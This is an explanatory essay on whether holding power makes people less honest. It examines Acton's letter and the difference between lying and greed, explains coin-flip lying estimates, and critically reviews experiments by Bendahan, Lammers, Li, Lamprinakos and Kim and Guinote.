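# Does concentrated power make people less honest?

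## What does it mean to say that power makes people less honest?

Whether power makes people less honest is an old question in political thought, and psychologists, economists and political scientists now study it using experiments and the records of people in office. The best-known answer comes from a letter that Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian, wrote on 5 April 1887 to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman who was writing a history of the papacy. Acton had reviewed Creighton's latest volumes critically, and in *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* the two men went on to argue about how a historian should judge popes and kings.

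Creighton thought that people engaged in great affairs deserved special consideration. Acton disagreed, writing that if historians presumed anything about rulers, they should presume against them, and more strongly as the rulers' power increased. No court could try a pope or a king, so historians had to hold them responsible instead. He went on to write that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

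People often quote Acton's remark without "tends to". Liberty Fund's *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, the library page that introduces the letters, gives it as "power corrupts". The omission matters because a tendency allows for exceptions, so testing it requires comparing averages. Acton made no such comparison. He offered a list of bad rulers and a rule for historians. The crimes he listed were mostly killings, including those of the Inquisition, Elizabeth I asking a gaoler to murder Mary Stuart, and William III ordering the destruction of a clan. The letter is a good source for the suspicion of power, but it hardly mentions lying, so it is poor support for the claim that power makes people liars.

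### Power, honesty and things that look like dishonesty

Power means having the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others who cannot do the same in return. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues use nearly the same definition in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, and derive two quantities from it, the number of options a person has and the number of people who depend on the choice. One can be high while the other is low. A head teacher may have a thousand pupils but be bound by many rules, while a landlord with two tenants may do much as he likes.

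Power is concentrated when one person or a small group has it and few others can refuse, check or remove them. A founder who runs a company and also holds most of the votes has concentrated power, unlike a chief executive who has a great deal of power but whom an independent board can dismiss.

An honest person does not lie, mislead or withhold what she owes others, and she keeps her promises. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* defines lying as "intentionally making a false statement", which excludes sincere mistakes. The definition also excludes a manager who switches off the complaints line and then tells his board that no customer complained this month. His statement is true, but it misleads them. Candour is the related duty to tell those who oversee you what they need to know without being asked. It weighs heavily on powerful people because their overseers often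 have no other way of finding out.

A person can be selfish without being dishonest, as when a leader openly takes the biggest share of the money. Much of the research that people cite for "power corrupts" is about this kind of greed. For instance, Bendahan and colleagues recorded how much randomly appointed leaders paid themselves, and no leader had to lie to do it. Theft is somewhat closer to dishonesty, since thieves usually have to hide what they did, but the amount of missing money is still not a measure of how much people lied.

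The usual measures therefore differ considerably in what they can show. The list below ranks them roughly by how closely the behavior they measure resembles lying.

1. False statements on the record, such as published accounts or official declarations, where somebody can later show that the author knew the truth. These are lies or near relatives of lies, with real stakes. Only the ones that came to light enter the count.
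2. Sender–receiver games. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies*, describe the standard version: a sender knows which of two options pays the other player more, and sends that player a true or a false message about it. The researcher sees each lie, and a real person loses by it. Some senders tell the truth because they expect the receiver to disbelieve them. Gerlach and colleagues class that as honest; on a definition that includes misleading, it is not.
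3. Coin-flip and die-roll tasks, in which people report a private result and collect money according to the report. A false report is a lie, but the researcher can detect it only across a group, and the victim is usually nobody more definite than the experimenter.
4. Matrix tasks. People search grids for pairs of numbers that add up to 10 and then report how many they found. Some miscount or wrongly believe that they have found a pair, so errors pass for lies.
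5. Questionnaires about character. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 studies with 5,002 participants, and people with higher scores on a trait called Honesty-Humility cheated less. So the answers carry some information. They are still people's descriptions of themselves, and a liar can describe himself as honest.
6. Selfish payouts, theft and bribe-taking, where the measure need not contain any statement at all.

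### Three explanations for the same lie

Suppose that a shop assistant wins promotion to manager, and that a year later the owner finds invented overtime on her timesheets.

The change explanation is that holding power made her less honest. After twelve months of giving orders that nobody disputed, she came to feel that timesheet rules were for other people. The selection explanation is that she was already like this, and that less honest people are more likely to seek or win such jobs. Perhaps she got this one by claiming her colleagues' sales as her own. The opportunity explanation is that her character hasn't changed but her situation has. A manager used to countersign her timesheet and now nobody does, and an hour of overtime is worth more at her new grade.

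The timesheets look the same in all three cases. The explanations can all be true at once, and Acton's letter has traces of each. "Tends to corrupt" is about power changing people. But Acton also thought that great men were "almost always bad men" even when they had influence and no authority, which sounds more like selection. His complaint that the law could not reach rulers is about opportunity. Creighton, replying four days later, called the figures in his history "men like myself, sorely tempted by the possession of power". That is close to the opportunity explanation, since it describes ordinary people in a position that would tempt most of us.

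The distinction affects how much blame a ruler deserves, since one corrupted by his office is partly its victim. The historian Herbert Butterfield observed that Acton's thesis could excuse a ruler as much as condemn him.

It affects remedies even more. Brian Klaas, who wrote *Corruptible*, said on the Art of Manliness podcast that change and selection both happen, and that someone who was awful before gaining power calls for a different solution than someone power made bad. If the job changed the shop manager, the owner might rotate it among the staff. If a liar won the job, the owner should look harder at how he promotes people. If the problem was the missing countersignature, he can bring it back and keep the manager.

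A count of scandals is a weak guide to whether power makes anyone less honest, because it mixes how often people lie with how often someone catches them. Klaas, quoted in Leading Blog's *Corruptible* (2022), thinks that we overrate how much power corrupts, partly because the powerful live "under the microscope". Suppose a shop's takings fall short, and the owner checks the manager's timesheets line by line but never opens the assistants'. Managers and assistants could lie equally often, and managers would still account for most of the known lies. Power can also help people hide their lies, since a manager with the key to the filing cabinet can remove a false timesheet.

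### What a lottery for power can settle

In ordinary life, most people who hold power wanted it and competed for it. Bendahan and colleagues give this as the main difficulty with field evidence, because power may corrupt people, but it is equally possible that people who are already corrupt seek it. Statistical methods can correct for this, but they are hard to apply well.

A lottery avoids this problem. Econlib's *Can We Pick Better Leaders?*, a review of Klaas's book, makes the point that choosing political leaders at random is one way to get leaders who are no worse than everyone else. Experimenters do this on a small scale by randomly assigning a few hundred people to lead or follow. At the start, the two groups contain about the same share of liars, ambitious people and people short of money, apart from chance differences. If the leaders then lie more, it cannot be because liars sought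 the job.

Even when a lottery decides who gets power, those who get it may act less honestly because they have more opportunity. The lottery also gives them everything that comes with power, including larger sums to handle and no need for a second signature. In the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, some of the leaders with more power had an extra option that paid them more than any other option, so a leader could take more without having changed.

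To test whether power changes people, a researcher has to give everyone the same chance to lie *after* some of them have held power, with the same money at stake and the same risk of exposure. Any remaining difference in lying is then a difference in the people. Another approach is power priming, which makes people feel powerful for a few minutes without giving them more opportunities to lie. For example, a researcher might ask them to recall a time when they had power. Bendahan and colleagues object that remembering power is not the same as having it, and that participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to see and act accordingly.

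Even a well-run experiment that assigns power by lottery only shows how power affects the people who turned up at the laboratory. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes experiments as useful for learning the "pure effects of power", but also reports that power attracts different people when they think of it as a responsibility rather than an opportunity. People who spend ten years trying to get power may react to it differently. Being in charge of strangers for twenty minutes may also affect a person less than running a company for twenty years.

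### Counting lies that nobody sees

Few people will admit to a researcher that they lie, and people tend to be honest when they know someone is checking. The coin-flip task avoids both problems. Each participant tosses a coin in private and reports the result, and one side wins a prize. Nobody can tell whether any particular winner lied, but a fair coin lands on the winning side about half the time, so if well over half of a large group report a win, some of those reports are false.

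The arithmetic is short. Call the share of people who report a win h, and the share of losers who lie L. About half of the group really won, and they report it. The other half lost, and a share L of them claim a win anyway. So

h = 0.5 + 0.5 × L, which gives L = (h − 0.5) / 0.5.

Suppose 100 people play a game with even odds and 60 report a win. About 50 should have won, so the other 10 reports must have come from the 50 or so who lost. That means about 20% of the losers lied, which matches the formula: (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2. For games with other odds, *A Method to Estimate Mean Lying Rates and Their Full Distribution* (Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval, 2018) gives the general version, (r − q) / (1 − q), where r is the share of people who report the better result and q is the chance of actually getting it.

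Wenzel, Schindler and Reinhard (2017), in *General Belief in a Just World Is Positively Associated with Dishonest Behavior*, had 501 Americans toss a coin for entry to a raffle for a $100 voucher, and 63.3% claimed to have won the toss. About half should have won by chance, so about 13.3% of all the participants lied, about 21% of the claimed wins were false, and about 26.6% of the losers lied. These percentages are easy to confuse, and the last is usually the one to compare across groups, because only the losers had any reason to lie.

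The formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that nobody who won reports a loss. This seems safe, because Garbarino and colleagues cite an experiment with a die that secretly transmitted each roll, in which people under-reported 9 times out of 2,880. The second assumption, that exactly half of the group won, is less safe. If three people out of four report heads, the formula implies that half of the losers lied, but four honest people will get exactly three heads a quarter of the time. Even with 100 people, the estimate is very uncertain. If 60 of them report wins, Garbarino and colleagues estimate that 19.6% of the losers lied, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4% to 33.7%. The ordinary textbook interval is even wider, from about 1% to 39%.

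Research on power has to compare two groups, which is harder still. If 65 of 100 leaders and 55 of 100 followers report a win, the formula estimates that 30% of losing leaders lied, compared with 10% of losing followers. That difference is large, but if leaders and followers were equally honest, chance alone would produce a gap of that size, in either direction, about one time in seven.

Die-roll tasks work on the same principle. A fair die averages 3.5, so if people earn a dollar per dot and report an average of 4.2, some of them are lying. Unlike a coin, a die also lets people lie a little, by calling a 3 a 4, so the average doesn't show how many people lied. If 100 people report an average of 4.2, their total is about 70 dots higher than expected. Fourteen people could have reported a 6 after rolling a 1, or 70 people could have each added one dot. The full spread of reports helps distinguish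 these cases, since many more sixes than expected would point to outright lying.

Because such tasks don't reveal whether any individual lied, researchers can use them with people who have careers to protect. Janezic and Gallego (2020) did so with 816 Spanish mayors in *Eliciting preferences for truth-telling in a survey of politicians*. Most participants in such research have held less prominent positions. Gerlach and colleagues pooled 565 experiments with coins, dice, matrices and messages, covering 44,050 choices, and found more dishonesty in laboratories than in the field. For almost every measure of dishonesty, they also found substantial signs of publication bias, the tendency to publish striking results and leave dull ones unpublished. A large gap between leaders and followers in a small published study may therefore be due partly to chance and publication bias.

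## Do people cheat more when an experimenter gives them power?

Few experiments randomly assign power and then measure lying among people who all have the same chance to lie, and their results conflict. In one, people who remembered having power cheated more. In others, people with power lied less than people without it, or power either increased or decreased cheating depending on what people had just been thinking about. The most striking effect of power comes from an experiment in which powerful people had more to gain and nobody needed to lie.

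### Dice and remembered power

The psychologists Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky published *Power Increases Hypocrisy* in 2010. In their first experiment, 61 Dutch students wrote about a time when they had power or a time when they lacked it. About half of the students then rolled two ten-sided dice, alone in a cubicle, to determine how many lottery tickets they would get, from 0 to 99. The prizes were €100, €50 and €25, and nobody checked the rolls. An honest group should average about 50 tickets. Students who had written about having power claimed more tickets than those who had written about lacking it. If power made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 25 (p = .04).

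The other students judged whether it is acceptable to overstate travel expenses. Those who felt powerful were stricter, though the evidence for this was weaker than for the dice result (p = .08). This contrast is why the title includes the word "hypocrisy", but different students did the judging and the dice rolling, so no single student both condemned cheating and cheated.

This is a good design for testing the change explanation, since everyone had the same dice, prizes and privacy. But only about 15 students in each group rolled the dice, and two completely honest groups of that size would differ by 10 tickets or more about a third of the time. The study also had no group that remembered something neutral, so the gap could mean that feeling powerful made people cheat more or that feeling powerless made them cheat less.

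The next three experiments, with 172 students, used ratings instead of dice. One assigned students the role of prime minister or civil servant in a simulated bureaucracy, one used the memory task again, and one used a word-search puzzle that brought power to mind. The students then rated how acceptable it was to speed when late, to leave extra wages off a tax return, or to keep a stolen bicycle that the thief had abandoned. Some rated their own conduct and some rated another person's. On a nine-point scale, "prime ministers" rated their own speeding 7.6 and someone else's 6.3, while "civil servants" rated both about the same. In the other two experiments, powerless students were harder on themselves than on others.

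The fifth experiment asked people to remember having power that they deserved or power that they didn't, then to rate how acceptable it was to keep a bicycle. Those who remembered deserved power rated keeping it themselves at 6.9 and another person keeping it at 5.1. Those who remembered undeserved power gave ratings of 3.9 and 6.0. Lammers and his co-authors concluded that power breeds hypocrisy through a sense of entitlement, which people lack when they think they shouldn't be in charge. If so, the rulers to worry about are those who are sure of their right to rule. However, the experiment measured opinions about keeping a bicycle and gave nobody a chance to lie, so it isn't evidence that undeserved power makes people more honest.

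Stapel's involvement is another reason to treat the paper with caution. Tilburg University suspended him in 2011 for inventing data, and a Dutch inquiry then found fraud in dozens of his papers, which journals retracted. The Association for Psychological Science's page for *Power Increases Hypocrisy* has no retraction notice. This suggests the inquiry did not find fraud in this paper, but it doesn't prove that anyone confirmed the data were genuine. Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. Two of the main tests have figures that fit 72 and 74 participants, but the experiments had 88 and 42, respectively. These may be typing errors, because other tests in the same experiments match the correct totals. Even if every number is correct, an experiment with 15 people per group needs to be repeated with many more.

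### Leaders who divide real money

Bendahan and colleagues gave people real power instead of asking them to remember having it. They recruited 478 students from three business classes at a Swiss university and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to split money with either one follower or three, all sitting in the same room. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190, with 100 points worth $5.60. The leader could keep this split or choose one of the alternatives below.

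| Option | Leader's gain or loss | If there is one follower | If there are three, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing | −10 | +20 | +20 |
| Selfish | +50 | −60 | −20 |
| Very selfish (for some leaders only) | +150 | −180 | −60 |

Both selfish options waste money, since the followers together lose 6 points for every 5 that the leader gains. Some leaders had only the first three options, and others had all four. Bendahan and colleagues counted a leader as more powerful if he had more followers or more options, and 90 other students who read descriptions of similar set-ups agreed. On a seven-point scale, these students rated the power of a leader with one follower and three options at about 4.7, one with three followers at 5.2, and one with three followers and four options at 5.8.

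Leaders with the least power, who had one follower and three options, had a predicted probability of .39 of choosing a selfish option. The probability was .61 with three followers, .59 with a fourth option, and .78 with both. Going from the least to the most power, as the experiment defined it, therefore doubled the predicted rate of selfish choices. Leaders were chosen by lottery, so this can't be because selfish people were more likely to become leaders.

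The result could still be due to opportunity. Adding followers put more people under the leader, but it also spread the harm, so that three followers lost 20 points each instead of one losing 60. A leader who was willing to take up to 30 points from any one person would leave the default alone with one follower and take the money with three. Power would seem to have corrupted her, even though her scruples hadn't changed.

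Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They reply that politicians who steal public money also take only a little from each citizen, and that fixing the loss per follower would have made the leader's own gain grow with the number of followers. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the leaders changed, because the same person finds it easier to steal when each victim loses less.

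Adding the fourth option has a similar flaw, since it raised the most that a leader could gain from $2.80 to $8.40. It also increased the number of selfish options from one in three to two in four, so leaders choosing at random would have made a selfish choice 50% of the time instead of 33%. Leaders presumably didn't choose at random, but that 17-point difference is nearly as large as the observed rise from .39 to .59.

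And none of these choices required a lie.

### What it costs to break a norm

Bendahan and colleagues explain their prediction with a formula for how satisfied a leader is with a choice. Writing c for the cost of breaking a norm, it is

U = L + l·x − c(p) × max(x − n, 0).

Here x is how far the leader goes in favoring himself, L is the money he starts with, and l is what he gains from each further step. The norm n is the furthest that other people think a leader may go. The last term is his discomfort at going beyond n, where c(p) is the discomfort per step for a leader with power p. The "max" means he feels none until x passes n.

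Each step up to the norm earns him money and doesn't make him feel bad, so he takes it. Each step beyond the norm earns him l but feels as bad as losing c(p), where p is his power, so he continues only if l is larger than c(p). If a step earns 5 points and feels as bad as losing 7, he stops at the norm. If more power makes the step feel only as bad as losing 3, he has a net gain of 2 points on each step beyond the norm and goes as far as the rules allow.

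Bendahan and colleagues assume that c falls as power rises, citing earlier research in which powerful people seemed less bothered by norms and by other people's suffering. This assumption expresses the change explanation algebraically. But the experiment didn't measure c, and a leader whose feelings never change could make the same choices. Suppose that breaking the norm at all feels as bad to him as losing 100 points, however much power he has. He would refuse to break it for a gain of 50 points but would break it for a gain of 150. Study 1 can't distinguish him from a leader whose c falls as his power rises.

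### Honest leaders with more power

Study 2 tests honesty more closely because the leaders had first said what a leader should do. Before anyone knew who would lead, all participants chose the option they thought a "responsible leader" would take. About 81% chose the default, 16% chose sharing and 3% chose the selfish option, and the experimenters announced these results. Then 168 leaders made 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. All of them started with one follower and three options. The experimenters randomly selected 72 leaders to receive two more followers in the second stage and an additional, very selfish option in the third. The other 96 kept one follower and the original three options throughout.

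Most of the leaders had rejected the selfish option in the poll. Of these, 46.8% of those who never got extra power didn't choose it once in the last two stages, compared with 19.4% of those who did get extra power. The stakes were real, with leaders earning $59 on average. Saying what is right and then doing something else is hypocrisy in the ordinary sense. But answering a poll isn't making a promise, and the followers couldn't have relied on the answers because they had no decisions to make.

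For leaders who gained power, the predicted chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage was .20 at the start, .25 after they got more followers and .39 after they got the very selfish option. Only the first increase could plausibly be due to chance (p = .06). So selfishness rose most when the maximum a leader could gain from a decision tripled. Selfishness hardly changed among the other leaders.

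Weeks earlier, the participants had filled in a personality questionnaire that included a scale for honesty. Bendahan and colleagues expected leaders who scored high on honesty to resist the effects of power. These leaders did make fewer selfish choices to begin with, but extra power increased their selfish choices about as much as everyone else's.

Leaders with higher honesty scores still made fewer selfish choices in the last stage (the correlation was −.22, compared with −.30 in the first stage). A sample of 168 leaders is also too small to rule out a modest protective effect. Li and colleagues, whose experiments come next, cite work by DeCelles and colleagues that found such an effect with a different measure. In that work, power made people more selfish only if being a moral person mattered little to them, and made them less selfish if it mattered a lot.

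Power also increased selfish choices about twice as much in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone, which is why the paper's title mentions testosterone. This result also concerns greed, and it comes from one sample of students.

### Lies that make people look successful

Most experiments on power and cheating use money as the incentive to cheat. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* (Li, Chen and Hildreth, 2022) instead studied lies that make the liar look good, such as claiming a success at work that hasn't happened. It predicted that these lies would come mainly from people with little power, because they feel less valued and want to make up for it.

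In the first study, 230 Chinese executives on part-time MBA courses imagined having worked on five mergers during the year, two of which were complete. They then filled in the blanks in a speech to colleagues about how many mergers they had completed and how much revenue these had brought in. About a third overstated the number. Those who reported having less power in their real jobs were more likely to do so, and each step down a six-point scale of power was associated with about two-thirds higher odds of lying about the number. The pattern for revenue was similar but weaker (p = .098). This is only a correlation, and executives with little power may differ from the others in many ways.

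The remaining three studies randomly assigned participants to imagine having or lacking power. In Study 2, 164 doctoral students at American research universities imagined having either plenty of funding, data and assistants or too little. They then had to describe an unsubmitted paper in a progress report. Of those who imagined having too little, 43% falsely listed the paper as "under review", compared with 28% of those who imagined having plenty.

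In Study 3, 562 people with full-time jobs imagined working on a three-person team at a consulting firm. Some were the leader, who controlled the budget and decided whom to hire and fire. Others were a support worker, who controlled nothing, or an assistant leader, whose power was in between. A control group got no information about rank. In the scenario, their managers asked at a performance review whether they had won any contracts. They had nearly won one, but nobody had signed. Among support workers, 26% said they had a contract, compared with 20% of assistant leaders, 15% of leaders and 20% of the control group. The difference between support workers and leaders was statistically significant. The difference between support workers and the control group was not, so it is unclear whether powerlessness made people lie more or power made them lie less.

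In Study 4, with 536 people, 27% of the low-power group and 19% of the high-power group told the lie. This time, half of the participants first wrote about why a value such as creativity or friendship mattered to them, which usually makes people feel better about themselves. Among them, power no longer made a clear difference to how likely they said they were to lie. Li and colleagues say this supports their view that low esteem causes the lies. But the exercise had no detectable effect on answers to the yes-or-no question.

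Participants in these four studies only said what they would do in an invented situation, so the studies did not measure actual lying. Someone who tells a researcher that she would lie is being honest about it. A more guarded person would tick the honest answer and then lie at her next review. If having power makes people more guarded about their image, the studies would make the powerful look more honest than they are.

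The imagined jobs also differed in ways other than power. A doctoral student whose money is running out needs a publication more than a student with years of funding does, and a support worker may have more at stake in a review than the person who runs the team. Li and colleagues tested several rival explanations in Study 3, including the wish to seem competent and the perceived risk of exposure, but found support only for the feeling of low esteem. They did not test whether the weaker party had more to gain.

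If that is what happened, these results agree with those of Bendahan and colleagues better than they seem to. The powerful took more in the Swiss experiments, where they had the larger prize, while the powerless lied more in the imagined offices, where they had the greater need. Power would then affect honesty less by changing people's character than by changing what they still have to gain. A chief executive, for example, has little need to inflate a progress report but may gain a great deal by inflating the company's profits.

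### Power as an amplifier

Lamprinakos, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Power can increase but also decrease cheating depending on what thoughts are validated*, offer a different way to reconcile the results. They think that feeling powerful makes people confident, and therefore surer of whatever they have just been thinking, whether they were thinking that cheating is exciting or that it is shameful.

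In their first study, 308 Greek students listed three good things or three bad things that people might feel when they cheat. They then did the same kind of memory task as in the dice experiment, and finally rated how likely they were to be unfaithful to a partner. Among those who felt powerful, the average rating on a nine-point scale was 4.8 after good thoughts and 2.5 after bad ones. Among those who felt powerless it was 3.9 and 3.3. (Having a partner was a condition of taking part, but 103 students said at the end that they had none. The pattern remained without them.)

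The second study measured actual cheating. The researchers gave 345 online workers a matrix task of 20 grids and offered $0.20 for each grid solved. They then showed the workers a fake error message claiming that the program had lost their answers, and asked them to report their own scores. The program had in fact kept the answers, so the researchers could see how much each worker overclaimed. On average, people solved about three grids and overclaimed by about five.

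Powerful workers overclaimed by 7.0 grids if they had listed good thoughts about cheating and by 2.6 if they had listed bad ones. Powerless workers overclaimed by 5.8 and 4.4 grids, respectively. A second task, with anagrams and lottery tickets, gave a similar pattern. In both tasks, what people had been thinking about had a larger effect on cheating when they felt powerful (p = .020 and .023).

The claim in the title, that power can both increase and decrease cheating, has weaker support. Testing it requires comparing powerful and powerless people who had the same thoughts. The second study has four such comparisons, and only one reaches the usual threshold of p < .05. It found that powerful people with negative thoughts about cheating cheated less on the anagrams than powerless people with the same thoughts. None of the comparisons clearly shows that power increased cheating.

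It is also hard to apply this result to people in office. The researchers gave participants these thoughts minutes before measuring their effect, and they tested no group that had only its own opinions. Power's effect on ordinary people's honesty would depend on what they usually think about cheating. On this account, someone who already sees a little deception as part of the job would deceive more once promoted, and someone who hates deception would deceive less.

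### Approach and inhibition

Many of these researchers draw on approach-inhibition theory, which Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson set out in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). People with power have many rewards within reach and are free to pursue them, so the theory predicts that they will notice rewards more, feel better, think faster and less carefully, and act with less restraint. People without power face more threats, punishments and limits, so it predicts that they will watch for danger, feel worse, think more carefully, pay attention to what others want and hold themselves back.

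Power could lead people to cheat by making them notice possible gains more than risks. For example, someone who notices the money from a false expense claim more than the risk of exposure is more likely to submit it. This account fits experiments by Kim and Guinote, cited by Lamprinakos and colleagues, in which power increased cheating when people were thinking about gains but made no difference when they were thinking about losses.

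But approach-inhibition theory could equally predict that power makes people more candid. Telling the board about a failed product takes nerve, and a junior employee who keeps quiet about it is inhibited in the theory's sense. Lying also takes effort and care, so people who act on impulse may blurt out the truth. The theory is about how boldly people act, and whether a bold person lies or makes an awkward admission depends on which they want to do.

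The theory explains boldness well. Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) tested it in *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in the journal *Psychological Bulletin*. They covered 813 samples and 269,534 people, and they consider the theory "well-supported". Power was more strongly linked to approach than lack of power was to inhibition, and it affected behavior mostly through people's emotions. Lying is not among the eight outcomes in the theory, so the meta-analysis provides little direct evidence about honesty.

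*Why power makes people bolder*, published by the W. P. Carey School of Business at Sabey's university, describes the findings. Power was linked to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. Sabey compares power to caffeine, which strengthens what would normally be there. Lamprinakos and colleagues found something similar with planted thoughts. If power works this way, the choice of who gets it is especially important.

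Two other meta-analyses deal more directly with good and bad conduct. Zhang and Wei pooled 132 samples and found that unethical behavior rose with power and fell with status, the respect a person gets from others. Power and status usually come together, so a study that measures only one may pick up the effect of the other. The finding about status also fits Li and colleagues' idea that people lie to make up for a lack of esteem. If they are right, people with power but little respect would behave worst. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found no significant effect of momentary power on helpful behavior, which is hard to reconcile with Sabey's conclusion that powerful people help more. This may be because Zhu and colleagues looked at a feeling that lasts for minutes, while many people in studies of power have had it for years.

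### How far to trust power priming

Power priming makes people feel more powerful, at least for a short time. In the two studies by Lamprinakos and colleagues, people who had written about having power rated how powerful they felt 1.6 and 1.0 points higher on a nine-point scale. These ratings don't show whether priming also makes people more dishonest.

Their second study is also the closest thing to a large repeat of the dice experiment. It used the same kind of memory task and gave 345 people a chance to cheat for money, compared with about 30 who rolled the dice. Half had just listed good thoughts about cheating and half had listed bad ones, so if power generally makes people cheat more, the effect should still appear when the two halves are averaged. But on average the powerful overclaimed by about 4.8 grids and the powerless by about 5.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.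 The study isn't an exact replication, because the students who rolled the dice hadn't listed any thoughts first, but it is evidence against a sizable general effect.

The results that do show an effect mostly have p-values close to the .05 cutoff for significance. If an effect is real and a study is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting it, about three-quarters of the significant results should have p-values below .01. The p-value was .04 for cheating with the dice, and .048, .02 and .024 for the yes-or-no lies in Li and colleagues' three experiments. Four results are too few for a formal test, but many p-values just under .05 are a common sign that researchers have published their successes and left out their failures. That is less likely for the last two experiments, because Li and colleagues registered their plans in advance. The more likely problem with those two is that the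 effect is small.

The gaps between their low-power and high-power groups also shrink as the samples grow, from 15 percentage points with 164 people to 11 points with 288 and 8 points with 536. This often happens when small studies get published only if chance has exaggerated their results. But part of the last drop has another explanation, because half the people in that experiment had done the exercise meant to remove the effect.

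Pooling studies does not solve the problem, because a pooled average can also be distorted by the kind of publication bias that Gerlach and colleagues found in research on dishonesty. A meta-analysis with hundreds of thousands of participants gives a precise average of the studies it includes, but that average may differ from the average of all the studies researchers ran.

Even if priming has a reliable effect, we might not learn much from it about people who hold office. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled 245 samples and separated the power people actually have, such as a chief executive's, from the power they feel they have. Having power made people feel powerful, which made them bolder and less restrained. But having power also directly made them more restrained. Priming makes people feel powerful without giving them a real position,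 with staff to pay or a board to report to, so it can capture only the first effect.

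## Do dishonest people seek power, or does office change them?

People apply for positions of power, campaign for them or win promotion, so a dishonest person in charge may have been dishonest before taking the job. Studies of character before and after people rise suggest that forceful people end up in charge somewhat more often and cheat somewhat more. But this explains only a small part of the link between power and cheating, and very few researchers have isolated the effect of office itself.

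### Dominant people and loaded dice

In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) argue for the selection explanation from five studies with 1,366 people. They think the relevant trait is dominance, a tendency to get one's way by being forceful and unafraid. They measured it with questionnaire statements such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way." They also measured prestige, the extent to which people feel that others respect them and value their skills.

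In the first study, 204 students rolled a die twice in private and got one raffle ticket for each dot they reported. More dominant students tended to report higher totals (r = .255), with dominance accounting for about 6.5% of the variation in the totals. Prestige had no clear connection with the totals, and the study didn't measure power.

The second study tested 179 employees with ordinary jobs. They threw a virtual die five times and needed a total of at least 14 to qualify for an extra task that paid two and a half times as much per minute. The program always gave a total of 12, so the researchers knew that anyone who claimed 14 or more was lying. Sixty-three people lied. Kim and Guinote counted employees as powerful if they supervised others and were not near the bottom of their organisation. They report a correlation between power and lying that works out to 30 liars among the 65 powerful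 employees (46%) and 33 among the other 114 (29%).

That is a large gap, and opportunity can't explain it, since everyone had the same chance to cheat on the die roll. Kim and Guinote attribute it to the powerful employees being more dominant. They tested this by comparing powerful and less powerful employees who were equally dominant and felt equally respected. If bosses cheat more only because they tend to be dominant, the gap should disappear.

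Controlling for dominance reduced the coefficient for power, which measures how strongly power goes with lying, only from .360 to .299, so about five-sixths of it remained. The p-value rose from .029 to .082, above the usual significance threshold of .05. Kim and Guinote treat this as a sign that dominance is behind the link. But a result that only just reaches significance will lose it after almost any small change, and 179 people are too few to distinguish .299 from either zero or .360. Dominance did predict lying in its own right (p = .004). The study therefore supports the claim that dominant people cheat more, but gives little support to the claim that dominance explains why powerful people cheat more.

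Even the sixth that went away after the adjustment for dominance is hard to interpret. A woman who has run a department for ten years may agree that others know to let her have her way simply because they do. If her job made her dominant, adjusting for dominance removes part of power's effect on her and makes the explanation that office changes people look weaker than it is.

### Giving power to people whose characters are known

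Kim and Guinote saw this problem, and in the next two studies they measured dominance a week or more before giving anyone power. In the third study, 141 students worked in pairs on a task about an art gallery. The researchers told them they had used the questionnaire to identify the better leaders, but they actually chose the managers at random. Managers set their assistants' task, and the size of the voucher an assistant could win depended on the manager's evaluation.

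The students then tried six puzzles, only three of which had a solution, and learned that solving four would let them skip a test. Kim and Guinote had planned to see who claimed to have solved four or more, but a trial run suggested that too few students would lie on university premises. So they instead measured moral disengagement, the habit of justifying minor rule-breaking to oneself. Dominant students scored higher on it. Managers scored lower than assistants, but the difference was only narrowly significant after adjusting for dominance and prestige (p = .038) and not significant before (p = .052).

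This is weak evidence at best that power makes people honest, because nobody in the study told a lie. The managers also thought they had earned their position, which gave them respect as well as power. Zhang and Wei found that unethical behavior falls as status rises, so a result like this is to be expected. But it fits poorly with the experiment in which people who remembered having power they *deserved* excused their own behavior.

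In the fourth study, 178 working adults in Britain did the familiar memory task and were then paid ten pence for each puzzle they claimed to have solved. Remembering power had no detectable effect on how much they overclaimed (p = .40), another null result for power priming. Dominance had a small effect (p = .046), but when Kim and Guinote also adjusted for how much people wanted to do well at the puzzles, its coefficient fell from .162 to .139 and its p-value rose to .088. Nearly the same thing happened to power in the second study, so the two results should be interpreted the same way. It is more sensible to say that both effects are small and that neither sample was big enough than to say that both effects dropped out.

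The last study looked at breaking Covid rules instead of at money. In the summer of 2020, 664 members of local Facebook groups in a large European city, most of them women, reported how often they had broken the rules, for instance by going out for things that weren't essential. Those who supervised others at work reported breaking the rules slightly more often. Adjusting for dominance and prestige lowered the coefficient for power from .121 to .103, and the result again narrowly lost statistical significance (p rose from .035 to .073). Breaking lockdown rules isn't lying, and participants who admitted it were being honest with the researchers.

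In a secondary result, more dominant people broke more rules, but only among those with power at work. This is consistent with power amplifying traits people already have. However, the difference between the two groups narrowly missed significance (p = .053), and the employees in the dice study showed no similar pattern.

The table gives the simple correlations that Kim and Guinote report, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

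| People | Source of power | Measure | Dominance | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 students | Not measured | Reported die rolls | .26 | – |
| 179 employees | Their real jobs | False die total | .22 | .17 |
| 141 students | Random role | Moral disengagement | .22 | −.15 |
| 178 workers | Random memory task | Overclaimed puzzles | .18 | .08 |
| 664 residents (500 with jobs) | Their real jobs | Lockdown breaches | .14 | .09 |

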